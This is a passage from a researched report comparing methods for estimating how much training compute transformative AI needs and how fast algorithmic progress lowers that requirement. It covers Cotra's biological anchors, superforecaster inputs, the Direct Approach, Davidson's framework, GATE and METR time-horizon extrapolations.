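| Equivalent with 2020 algorithms | 10²⁹ | 10³³ | 8 × 10³⁵ |

A developer could afford the median compute requirement of the lifetime anchor by 2030, the short-horizon anchor by 2040, and the medium-horizon and genome anchors by 2050. The median requirements of the long-horizon and evolution anchors remain unaffordable. Cotra's full model also allows for wide uncertainty around each median and limits how far algorithms can improve. It gives about an 8% probability that the required compute is affordable by 2030, 46 or 47% by 2050, and 78% by 2100.

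Cotra's own forecast was close to the model's. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she recalls that in 2020 she put about 15% on transformative AI by 2036 and had a median of about 2050. The update moved her median to 2040, partly because she had overestimated the price of compute. Her 2020 figures assumed an older chip, ordinary rental prices and a utilization of one-third. The next chip was two to three times as powerful, large companies paid two to three times less, and utilization had improved to about half. Together these made compute six to fourteen times cheaper than she had assumed. However, she also became less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion on a training run by 2025.

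### What the superforecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute ran an early check on Cotra's inputs as part of its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022. The tournament included 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Some of its questions overlapped with Cotra's inputs, and 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of these.

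| Input | Cotra | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 (her 2022 figure) | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Halving time of compute prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Doubling time of that cost afterwards | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

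(Cotra's doubling time for spending is slightly longer here than in Epoch AI's summary because she expected the growth to slow as it neared the limit.)

With the superforecasters' numbers, Cotra's model gives only about a 20% chance that the compute will be affordable by 2050, and the median moves to about 2090. Their forecast of slower growth in spending makes the biggest difference. Hadshar stresses that the model's results differ from the superforecasters' own views. When asked directly, they gave a 3.75% probability of transformative AI by 2070, defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. The model with their inputs gives about 35%.

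By 2023, Epoch AI's estimates showed that the tournament's forecasts had gone wrong. A training run had cost more than $35 million, and both Cotra and the superforecasters had underestimated how much compute a dollar would buy, the superforecasters by more. Cotra's $1 billion still looked far too high at that point, at more than ten times the cost of the largest run so far. The superforecasters did better than Cotra on algorithms because they expected faster progress, though they were asked only about image recognition. Epoch AI's estimate from past data was faster still, with the compute needed for a given result halving about every nine months. The tournament had no question about the training requirement itself, so none of these comparisons test it.

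### How fast effective compute really grew

A later comparison of the assumed growth rates with measured ones explains much more of why Cotra's dates now look late. John Crox made it in 2025 as a report card on Tom Davidson's 2023 model. Davidson's model uses Cotra's training requirement and adds the effect of AI speeding up AI research, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Crox used Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and projections of what AI companies planned to do next. The blogger Scott Alexander applied the results to Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026).

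The table gives growth factors per year, so 2 means a doubling. The 2.8 comes from dividing the other assumptions Alexander gives, and the superforecasters' figures come from their halving and doubling times.

| | Cotra and Davidson | Superforecasters | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute of the largest run | 2.8 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 2.0 | 10.7 |

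Alexander reports that Cotra and Davidson forecast spending and the price of compute fairly accurately. Both ignored the growing length of training runs, which explains at least part of the remaining error in physical compute. Algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the total error on a logarithmic scale. Cotra had relied mainly on a single study of image recognition, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, an improvement by a factor of only 1.7 a year. She then assumed even slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers can't directly optimize something that nobody has built. Alexander attributes the low rate in the study to image recognition being an easy task by then, with most of the improvement already made, while far more remained to be gained at the frontier of AI. Cotra had said that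 she spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

With Epoch AI's growth rates, Davidson's model predicts AGI in 2030, whereas Davidson himself got 2043. Part of the speed comes from AI doing research, so this isn't quite a corrected version of Cotra's forecast, but a rough calculation without that effect gives nearly the same date. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and the medium-horizon anchor is 11.5 orders of magnitude higher. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, it reaches the anchor in eleven years, by 2031. At 3.6-fold a year it takes until 2041, and at 2.5-fold, the combined growth from Cotra's rates for the years after 2025, until 2049. Cost doesn't seem to rule out the 2031 date. The physical compute would have to reach about 10²⁹ FLOP, which would cost around $7 billion at Cotra's 2022 prices if they kept halving every 2.5 years.

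Alexander is impressed that correcting one or two inputs produces a date that agrees with current opinion. This agreement is a weak test, because current opinion might also be wrong. Crox found that effective compute grew much faster than Cotra expected, but his comparison doesn't show that 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, or any other amount, would be enough.

### Do one or two numbers do all the work?

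The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist objected early on that Cotra's model was mostly an assumption that Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computation, would continue. If the price falls for long enough, even an absurd requirement becomes affordable. He added that the forecast of algorithmic progress was based on one paper about image classifiers, and complained that Cotra had "spent time on the wrong things".

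Alexander replies that a forecast can depend on Moore's law and still be informative, just as it depends on no meteor hitting the Earth first. He adds that Moore's law turned out not to matter much, because AGI now seems likely to come before the law fails. But he concedes that nostalgebraist was right in spirit, and the rough calculation above supports this, since the dates of 2031 and 2049 come from the same anchor and differ only in the growth rate. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made a related criticism. He argued that Cotra had used single values for the improvement in algorithms and the fall in prices, and that a distribution for each would have shown how much the result depended on them. Cotra had given less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that forecasters now consider most likely.

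Alexander goes further and claims that the choice of anchor hardly matters, because the high and low ones cancel out and the distance to cover is so large anyway. This is only partly true. The short- and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart. Crossing that gap takes about seven years at 10.7-fold growth a year, but almost eighteen at 2.5-fold. Fast growth makes the choice of anchor less important, but it will matter again if growth slows before the requirement is met.

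He also thinks that recent progress has ruled out the shortest horizons, because METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, finds that they can already do tasks that take people hours. But Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience behind one training signal, and a model may handle much longer tasks than that, as OpenAI's Dota program did. If models that learned mostly by predicting the next token can now do hours of work, this suggests that short-horizon training goes further than Cotra feared and that the short-horizon anchor should get more weight.

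Early admirers of the report thought its structure would stay useful longer than its numbers. One commenter on Cotra's announcement compared it to a climate model and suggested that people who disagreed with her put in their own estimates. Someone who thinks data is the bottleneck, for example, can raise the requirement and then lower it over time at whatever rate data collection improves. This is a fair defense of the framework but a weaker one of the anchors, since anyone who supplies their own requirement no longer needs them.

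### Is evolution an upper limit?

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky conceded most of the specific criticisms he had heard but defended the method as a way to bound timelines. The evolution anchor seems the natural choice for an upper bound, because evolution produced human intelligence and repeating all of its computation might therefore be enough.

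The forecaster Nuño Sempere objected that Cotra had counted only the animals' nervous systems. A computer that repeated evolution would also have to simulate a world in which the animals could live, compete and die. Cotra thought the models would probably still take more computation than their surroundings, but she was less sure of this than of other points. One commenter on *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* accepted her hedges but complained about people who treat the figure as an actual upper bound.

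*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collected estimates of the computation needed to simulate the environment in which evolution took place. Sempere's estimates, from 5 × 10²⁷ to at least 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, are negligible beside the evolution anchor's 10⁴¹, but simulating the whole Earth down to its molecules would take about 10⁶⁰. Ege Erdil argued that we could only find ourselves on a planet where evolution had succeeded, so if it fails on most planets, a typical attempt would need more computation than ours did. He thought this might add as many as six orders of magnitude. In the other direction, Hobbhahn considered evolution such an inefficient search that he reduced the anchor's weight to 3%.

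Erdil also proposed a ceiling of 10⁴⁵ FLOP, based on converting the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun into computation at Landauer's limit. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced that limit with the efficiency of the human body or brain and got 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, slightly below Cotra's figure. These results are hard to reproduce from the method described. The Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts achieves 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, and at that efficiency 10¹⁶ seconds of sunlight would allow nearly 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Erdil's 10⁴⁵ is roughly what Landauer's limit allows for a single year of sunlight. Unless the calculations count only a tiny share of the energy, the sunlight ceiling is far above 10⁴¹ FLOP and doesn't narrow the estimate.

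This disagreement has little effect on the forecast dates. Cotra gives the evolution anchor a weight of 10%, and 10⁴¹ FLOP is already a hundred thousand times more than developers could afford by 2050 under her assumptions. Raising the estimate to 10⁴⁷ would mainly lower the probabilities for late in the century. The disagreement matters much more to the argument that transformative AI must arrive by a certain date because developers will by then have matched evolution's compute.

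### Does the brain tell us anything about the first working design?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole approach. He thought the brain's computation couldn't be used to estimate how much the first working AI will need, because that depends on a design nobody has found yet. As Alexander retells the argument, Yudkowsky expected a paradigm shift that a steady rate of "algorithmic progress" wouldn't capture. People learned to build airplanes between 1900 and 1920, but no calculation from the energy use of birds would have given the date. Yudkowsky also thought the forecast was too late, because if existing methods weren't going to succeed until the 2050s, the many people looking for better ones would probably find some before then.

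Alexander gives him credit for expecting an earlier date but not for his reasoning. Alexander argues that, up to early 2026, AI had improved mostly because developers built enormous data centers, and that progress had remained smooth enough to measure in effective compute, as Cotra assumed. The one recent break he sees came around 2024, with models that use more computation to think before they answer. He considers it too small to show up on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude.

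Critics replied in February 2026 that this was the kind of change Yudkowsky had predicted. They estimated that GPT-5 used less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, while each earlier generation had used about a hundred times more than the one before, and they attributed much of the recent speed-up to the extra thinking. Others defended Cotra, arguing that letting a model think for longer soon costs more than hiring a person, so it gives a one-time gain of perhaps two years and barely changes the long-run trend.

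The critics also attacked averaging over anchors. A chain of guesses can give a usable answer if each guess is roughly right. When five independent guesses are each off by about a factor of two, the errors partly cancel, and their product is typically off by less than a factor of five. But if one guess is unrelated to the truth, so is the product, and averaging several such products doesn't help. The critics thought the nematodes made this problem obvious, because how much worms compute has no bearing on how people became intelligent. David Roodman, an economist who reviewed a draft in April 2020, had a milder version of this worry. His main criticism in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* is of the report's "ecumenical" approach.

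The objection is convincing for the evolution anchor but much less so for the neural-network anchors. These use the brain's speed to guess how large the network must be, but they estimate the compute needed to train a network of that size from measurements of real networks. If the guess about size is off by a factor of ten, F and P both change, and the requirement moves by a factor of about 60, but at the measured growth rate this shifts the date by less than two years. A bigger danger is that the formula leaves out something a transformative model needs, in which case the error has no obvious limit in either direction.

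The formula also leaves out a tradeoff that matters for models that think before answering. Cotra fixes the computation a model uses per subjective second and estimates only how much training it needs. If a developer can reach the same ability with less training and more computation at each use, that ability has a range of possible training requirements, each paired with a different amount of computation per use. Developers will be able to afford to train some of these models long before they can afford to run them in large numbers.

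## Can the requirement be estimated from AI systems and the tasks they do?

Developers have measured how language models improve as training compute grows. If this trend continues, researchers should be able to calculate how much compute a sufficiently good model needs without guessing how large a brain-like network has to be. But it is hard to define "sufficiently good" in terms of something people can measure.

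### The Direct Approach

A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is the average, over text written by people, of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, start from a formula for the loss that DeepMind researchers published in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla:

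L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because human writing is never fully predictable. The other two terms add up to the excess loss, which shrinks as the model and its training data grow.

Training costs about 6ND FLOP. For a training budget of C, the loss is lowest when

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

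Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses A = 306, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, the excess loss is 716 × (C/6)^−0.154.

The excess loss is also the average amount of evidence that each token of human writing gives that a person, rather than the model, wrote it. Suppose a judge knows exactly how both of them write, starts out undecided, and reads until 90% sure which one wrote the text. The odds must then reach 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is 2.2. Since the judge ends up wrong one time in ten, the log odds move towards the truth by an average of 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2 = 1.76. The number of tokens the judge needs is therefore about 1.76 divided by the excess loss.

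For example, the best use of 10²⁵ FLOP is a model with 74 billion parameters and 23 trillion training tokens. Its excess loss is 0.062 + 0.075 = 0.137, so the perfect judge needs 13 tokens. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a trained expert needs more tokens than the perfect judge by a constant factor, and the median guess for that factor among Epoch AI's staff was 53. The expert would then need about 680 tokens, or roughly 500 words.

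Barnett and Besiroglu call this number the model's k-performance. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a chess program from another grandmaster, and nearly all games end sooner, the program probably plays about as well as a grandmaster. They assume, as Turing did, that a model indistinguishable from a competent person is itself competent. The reverse isn't true, since a Go program can play superbly but quite unlike a human. A model may therefore need less compute to become competent than to pass for a person, so they present the result as an upper bound.

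They apply this to science, on the view that AI which automates research would be transformative. An average scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens. The staff's guesses for the k-performance that a transformative model needs have a median of about 21,000 tokens, nearly four papers. An expert who is 53 times slower than the perfect judge will take that long if the perfect judge takes about 400 tokens. This requires an excess loss of 0.0044, and the model reaches it at

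C = 5 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

(DeepMind's own value for A was 406, which roughly doubles the answer.)

The post that introduced the method, *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, put the upper bound at about 10⁴⁰ FLOP and the central estimate between 10³⁰ and 10³⁵, assuming 2022 algorithms. Epoch AI's interactive model is meant to turn the bound into a best guess. It first lowers the probability of requirements near 10²⁵ FLOP, because models of that size had not had transformative effects. Then it multiplies each requirement's distance from 10²⁵, measured in orders of magnitude, by five-sevenths. The second step alone lowers a requirement of 5 × 10³⁴ FLOP to about 10³². Barnett's own central estimate was also about 10³², assuming 2023 algorithms.

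### How much of this did anyone measure?

The scaling law comes from experiments, but the two inputs that matter most, the required k-performance and the judge's slowness, come from an office poll. Excess loss falls so slowly with compute that a tenfold increase in the required k-performance multiplies the compute needed by about three million. If one paper's length is enough, the requirement is 10³¹ FLOP instead of 5 × 10³⁴. A tenfold increase in the judge's slowness divides the compute by the same factor of three million. The polled uncertainty about the two inputs gives a standard deviation of about seven orders of magnitude, so a range from 10²⁸ to 10⁴² FLOP covers only about two-thirds of the probability.

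The measured part is also less reliable than it looks, because the calculation extrapolates it by about ten orders of magnitude. Epoch AI gives β a standard deviation of 0.05. Raising β by one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.33, cuts the requirement about 700-fold. Convergence Analysis' *Now this is forecasting* reports that Epoch AI tried to reproduce DeepMind's fit in 2024 and found inconsistencies in the data.

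Epoch AI combined the requirement with forecasts of spending, chips and algorithms, and got a median date of 2029 for transformative AI, with a 57% probability by 2030. Convergence Analysis, which studies AI scenarios, varied the two polled inputs within limits it considered plausible. This moved the median a few decades later but could hardly move it earlier, because the model already assumes that 10²⁵ FLOP had not been enough.

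Barnett and Besiroglu propose two tests to reduce the uncertainty. In the first, volunteers would read a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it, with rewards for speed and for accurate confidence. The results would show how much slower people are than the perfect judge, and whether that factor stays constant across kinds of text. In the second, researchers would apply the method to tic-tac-toe, chess and Go, where they know how much compute it took to match people, and see which k-performance gives the correct amount. The second test seems more valuable, because it checks whether k-performance is related to skill.

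### Does text that passes for human show competence?

There is a good argument that near-perfect text prediction is strong evidence of ability. To predict the next line of a proof, or the next function in a large program, a model has to work out much of what the author worked out. A model that does this almost perfectly in every context, including on new problems, has some real command of the subject.

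However, a paper is only a record of research. A model could write a paper about an experiment nobody did, and readers couldn't tell from the text that it wasn't real, but the model would have discovered nothing. Scientists also never write down much of what they learn by trying things in a laboratory, so a low loss on papers may be little evidence that a model can do that part of the job.

The allowance for slow judges also seems to undermine the claim that the estimate is a strict upper bound. At 5 × 10³⁴ FLOP, a perfect judge would still identify the model's writing after 400 tokens, so 21,000 tokens contain about fifty times the evidence needed. The human expert misses most of the differences between the model's writing and a human's. If some of these are errors of reasoning, a compiler or an experiment may reveal them. Without the allowance, the estimate would be about 10⁴⁶ FLOP, which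 is too large to be a useful limit. The true requirement is presumably much lower, but the Direct Approach can't be used to work out how much lower.

Newer training methods raise the opposite doubt, that an upper bound from imitation may be valid but much too high. Developers now train "reasoning" models partly by reinforcement, rewarding them for solving problems rather than for writing what a person would have written. This doesn't contradict DeepMind's scaling law, which only describes how well a model predicts text after training on text. But after reinforcement, prediction of text is no longer a good guide to a model's ability. The model may become better at mathematics while its writing becomes less like a mathematician's, and it may get its best results by using more compute on each answer, which the law doesn't include. Epoch AI thought the bound was at most a few orders of magnitude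 above the true requirement, provided that models of this general kind remained dominant, and reinforcement makes that judgment less reliable. Reinforcement needs tasks whose results a computer can check, though, so imitation may matter more for other work.

### Automation one task at a time

The Direct Approach has a single threshold, but AI could transform much of the economy before it can do everything. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, therefore uses two. He estimates that, with 2020 algorithms, it would take 10³⁶ FLOP to train AI that can perform all cognitive tasks, and 10³² FLOP to train AI that can perform 20% of them, weighted by their economic value in 2020. The share of tasks AI can perform rises with effective compute between these two points.

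AI must be able to perform the tasks "readily", meaning that using it would be profitable and organizations could adapt their work to it within a year. Davidson estimates that AI at the 20% level could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy, because labor earns about half of the economy's roughly $100 trillion annual output and AI would take over a fifth of that work.

The 10³⁶ is the median of Cotra's distribution, so it comes from biology after all. Davidson also assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough in 2020, if experts had been given two to five years to experiment with it. The gap of four orders of magnitude is his own estimate, from several kinds of evidence:

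| Evidence | Gap it suggests, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 took about 300 times the training compute of GPT-2, and two more steps of that size might cross the gap | 5 |
| Language models seem likely to master some benchmarks long before others, and jobs vary more than benchmarks | More than 4 |
| People with larger brains score slightly higher on IQ tests | 2 |
| Some tasks may need training with much longer horizons | More than 5 |
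| Automating part of a job is awkward, so useful AI may have to be nearly complete | Smaller |

The evidence from brains shows how loose these arguments are. A 10% larger brain is associated with about 5 more IQ points, so by "extrapolating heroically" Davidson gets 120 more points for a brain ten times as large. That seems enough to cross the gap, and a model ten times as large might need a hundred times the training compute. But Davidson concedes that the comparison ignores how an AI can excel at some tasks and be hopeless at the rest, while people who are good at one intellectual task tend to be good at others. His range for the gap is one to eight orders of magnitude, and any value in it looks defensible.

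The two thresholds matter because AI that does part of AI research speeds up the rest. Using the same training requirements as Cotra, Davidson gets a median date of 2043 for full capability, while hers is 2053. He finds that a shortage of compute for running the AI seldom delays automation. The result depends much more on the training requirement, and one early user of the model preferred 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP to 10³⁶, which is about three million times higher. In the post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson also considers 10³¹ FLOP and finds that the step from 20% to 100% would then be significantly faster.

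Davidson's lower threshold, 10³² FLOP of effective compute, can be tested sooner than his upper one. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, the rate Crox measured, from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP in 2020, it will reach the lower threshold around 2029. That threshold would be too high if AI could readily perform a fifth of cognitive work well before then, and it would be too low if AI clearly couldn't by the early 2030s. But nobody has a good way to measure the share of tasks that AI could readily perform, as opposed to the share that companies have handed over to it.

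### GATE and the cost of running AI workers

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the whole economy, with an imaginary planner dividing output between consumption, chips, research and other investment. It has the same two thresholds for training. Full automation takes 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP, with a range of 10³³ to 10⁴¹, and automation starts to rise well above its present level at about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

The upper figure is again from Cotra, but GATE measures effective compute against a 2025 baseline, while she used 2020. If algorithms improved threefold a year in between, her estimate should have fallen about 240-fold, to roughly 10³⁴. GATE uses her original figure, so its central setting is harder to reach than her estimate implies. To support the lower figure, Epoch AI observed that current trends would add five orders of magnitude within a decade and that several studies expect substantial automation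 by then.

GATE goes further than Davidson's framework in setting out what each automated task costs to run. It ranks tasks from i = 0, the easiest, to i = 1, the hardest. One "digital worker", who does as much of a task as one person, needs

10^(15 + 9i) FLOP per year.

The estimated compute needed for the easiest and hardest tasks differs by nine orders of magnitude. Epoch AI based its estimate for the easiest task, roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP a year, on a program that reads 20 printed characters a second at about a million FLOP each. For the hardest, it started from Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s or 3 × 10²² FLOP a year, and raised it to 10²⁴ because the brain is known to be efficient. It allows for an error of two orders of magnitude in either direction. No data determine the requirements of the tasks in between, and Epoch AI assumes for convenience that they rise evenly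 on a logarithmic scale.

A worker at the hardest task needs 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which would take 32 chips running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and cost about $63 an hour at the rent assumed earlier of $2 per chip-hour. A worker in the middle of the ranking needs only 10¹² FLOP/s, so one such chip could run a thousand of them. DeepSeek's large V4 model uses about 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s when it writes 40 tokens a second. If future models can do the hardest work at that size and speed, GATE's figure for that work is nearly 8,000 times too high, but if they have to write thousands of hidden tokens for each useful one, the figure is about right.

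GATE also lets a developer make up for too little training by running the model for longer, the tradeoff missing from Cotra's formula. When a task calls for more training compute than the largest run so far has used, the compute needed to run the model rises with the square of the ratio between the two, up to a limit of 100,000 times. There can therefore be enough compute to train a system but far too little to use it. For example, after a training run of 10³⁴ FLOP, AI could just manage the hardest tasks, which call for 316 times as much training. But each worker would then need 10²⁹ FLOP a year, ten times what GATE assumes the whole world had available to run AI at the start of 2025.

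With GATE's standard settings, the planner's best policy is to invest about $25 trillion in AI, although no government or company acts as if investing that much were sensible. This is nearly a quarter of the model's initial world output of $110 trillion a year, and 125 times its initial spending on AI hardware of $200 billion a year. The best investment is this large even though rapid expansion of chip production is very expensive in the model.

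The $25 trillion figure more likely reflects what GATE assumes about its planner than investors badly underrating AI. In the standard version, the planner knows exactly how much compute full automation takes and that automation will follow once the compute is there. It also collects every benefit to society, which no company can do, and displaced workers move to other jobs at no cost. Epoch AI supplies optional settings that make the planner uncertain or cause it to undervalue research, and both should reduce investment. The $25 trillion is therefore poor evidence about the training requirement. GATE's outputs describe what would be worth doing if its assumptions were known to be true, so they shouldn't be read as forecasts of how much compute anyone will buy.

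### Forecasting from the length of tasks

METR measures how long people take to complete a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time, called its time horizon. Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, which suggests extrapolating the trend to forecast the year when they will be long enough for transformative AI. Compute becomes relevant when forecasters ask what makes horizons grow.

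The *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses effective compute to forecast AI's horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, released the model in December 2025 to replace the one it used there. In the new model, the horizon grows with effective compute until it reaches the length assumed for an "automated coder" that can take over all the coding in AI research. AI then speeds up research further, which improves the software and raises effective compute again. The new model predicts full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, largely because it has a lower estimate of how much AI will speed up research before that point.

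Discussion of the model gives a rough conversion between effective compute and the horizon. Over a year in which effective compute grows about 45-fold, the horizon grows about eightfold, so each doubling of the horizon takes about 3.6 times as much effective compute. If a 2025 model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP has a horizon of four hours, reaching a horizon of a working year, or 2,000 hours, would take about nine doublings. That requires about 90,000 times as much compute, or about 10³¹ FLOP with 2025 algorithms.

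But the doublings may get easier. A person who can carry out a one-year project probably needs few new skills for a two-year one. If each doubling takes 10% fewer orders of magnitude than the last, the one-year horizon needs only 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and the horizon becomes infinite at about 3 × 10³¹. (Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project discusses when horizons "go infinite" in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview.) The difference hardly shows in the data so far, but according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing this one parameter, out of 33, could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The note offers a model with eight parameters instead.

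One argument against the late dates is based on how much AI already helps researchers. If AI made AI research 1.6 times faster at the start of 2026, it had automated about 37.5% of the work, because 1/(1 − 0.375) = 1.6. If the share was at most 20% a year earlier and follows the usual S-shaped curve, it will reach 95% in about four more years at the same growth in compute. This is a sensible way to check the model against something other than task length, but the 1.6 is the AI Futures Model's own median, not a measurement, and small changes to the 20% and 37.5% shares alter the answer considerably.

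The more serious weakness is in how "effective compute" is measured. In the AI Futures Project's model, effective compute increased 10,000-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. If critics are right that physical compute increased less than tenfold, software accounts for the remaining factor of more than 1,000 within two and a half years. Software improvement on that scale is hard to measure except by how much better the models became. To the extent that forecasters measure it that way, they can't also cite the models' performance as evidence that effective compute predicts performance.

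Using only physical compute avoids this circularity but makes it hard to separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms. The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* compared METR's time horizons with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and found roughly the relation in its title. By that rule, going from four-hour tasks to 2,000-hour tasks takes 7,000 times as much compute, or 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP. But the models with more compute were generally also newer and had better algorithms, so the rule attributes the gains from both to compute. A developer who scaled up a 2025 design without improving it would probably need a good deal more.

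Even a reliable estimate of the compute needed for the automated coder would not be an estimate for human-level AI. The coder works on software, where a computer can check much of the result, and a time horizon set at a 50% success rate does not measure the reliability that most employers expect. The AI Futures Project's definition also requires the coder to be reasonably efficient, so a very expensive system that could do the same work might arrive several years earlier but would not count as an automated coder.

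### The estimates side by side

The last column restates each estimate for 2025 algorithms, assuming algorithms improve threefold a year. The task-length row is the example worked above, with steady doublings.

| Estimate | What the compute would buy | FLOP, and year of algorithms | FLOP with 2025 algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, lower threshold | 20% of cognitive tasks | 10³² (2020) | 4 × 10²⁹ |
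| GATE, lower threshold | The start of large-scale automation | 4 × 10³⁰ (2025) | 4 × 10³⁰ |
| Task length | Software tasks that take a person a year | 10³¹ (2025) | 10³¹ |
| Direct Approach, reduced to a best guess | Automated science | 10³² (2023) | 10³¹ |
| Direct Approach, median inputs | Scientific text that passes for human over 21,000 tokens | 5 × 10³⁴ (2022) | 2 × 10³³ |
| Davidson, upper threshold | All cognitive tasks | 10³⁶ (2020) | 4 × 10³³ |
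| GATE, upper threshold | All tasks | 3 × 10³⁶ (2025) | 3 × 10³⁶ |

GATE gives 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest training run at the start of 2025, so even the smallest requirement here is about 8,000 times larger. The two figures for all tasks differ 800-fold, mostly because of how GATE treats the base year. Without that treatment they would differ by a factor of three, which is unsurprising because they have the same origin. The Direct Approach has a different origin, and its median inputs give almost the same result as Davidson's upper threshold. This agreement is weak support for either figure, because the Direct Approach's uncertainty is seven orders of magnitude in each direction.

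## How fast do better algorithms lower the requirement, and how much compute does finding them take?

Compute requirements fall as algorithms improve, but researchers disagree about how fast. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the estimate of 10³¹ FLOP for year-long software tasks falls to 4 × 10²⁸ by 2030; at tenfold a year, it falls to 10²⁶. Published estimates for language models include rates near both of these, and some well above them.

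The basic method for measuring algorithmic progress is always to fix a level of performance, then compare how much compute it first took to reach that level with how much later methods need.

### Image recognition, 2012 to 2019

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used the accuracy of AlexNet as their benchmark. AlexNet is the 2012 image classifier that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, its top five guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time. Hernandez and Brown trained later networks only until they matched this score, and calculated each network's training compute by multiplying the FLOP per training image by the number of images processed. The table shows how much compute each successive record-holder saved relative to AlexNet.

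| Network | Fewer passes through the data | Less compute per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 11× | 0.38× | 4.3× |
| MobileNet | 8.2× | 1.35× | 11× |
| ShuffleNet, version 1 | 3.8× | 5.5× | 21× |
| ShuffleNet, version 2 | 4.5× | 5.5× | 25× |
| EfficientNet | 22× | 2.0× | 44× |

GoogLeNet used more compute per pass than AlexNet but needed so many fewer passes that it used less in total. Over seven years, the compute needed fell 44-fold, or by half every 16 months, the rate Cotra relied on. Hardware became about 11 times more efficient over the same period through Moore's law.

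The figure of 44 depends on some incidental choices. AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the saving would have been 30-fold. The choice of performance threshold can matter much more. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that an early design can reach an easy threshold with modestly more compute, so algorithms seem to have improved little. The same design might need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard threshold, so algorithms seem to explain nearly all the progress.

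Progress also varied between tasks. In machine translation, Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold saving in three years, a halving every six months.

Hernandez and Brown thought that 44-fold probably understated progress, because the measurement starts only once a network has reached the chosen level. Much of the improvement may come earlier, in making the ability feasible at all. They guessed that scaling up DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play video games, until it matched AlphaGo at Go could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used. If that is typical, the requirement for an ability that no system has yet may be falling faster than any measured rate. Cotra drew the opposite conclusion, because researchers can't directly optimize something nobody has built. Neither argument is based on a measurement, so it is unclear whether to raise or lower the rate for transformative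 AI.

### Language models

Few people retrain old language models to see how much compute they need, so researchers usually infer the rate from models that already exist. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Anson Ho and colleagues collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with their parameter counts, training data and scores on standard tests of text prediction. They fitted a scaling law like DeepMind's Chinchilla formula, but let each parameter and each training token count for more every year:

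N_eff = N × e^(g(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(h(Y − Y₀)),

where Y is the year of the model and Y₀ a reference year. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the two growth rates add up. If effective parameters double in a time T_N and effective data in a time T_D, effective compute doubles in

T_C = 1 / (1/T_N + 1/T_D).

The estimated halving time for the compute requirement was 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an improvement of about 2.7-fold a year, which people usually round to three, with a range of 1.8-fold to about sixfold.

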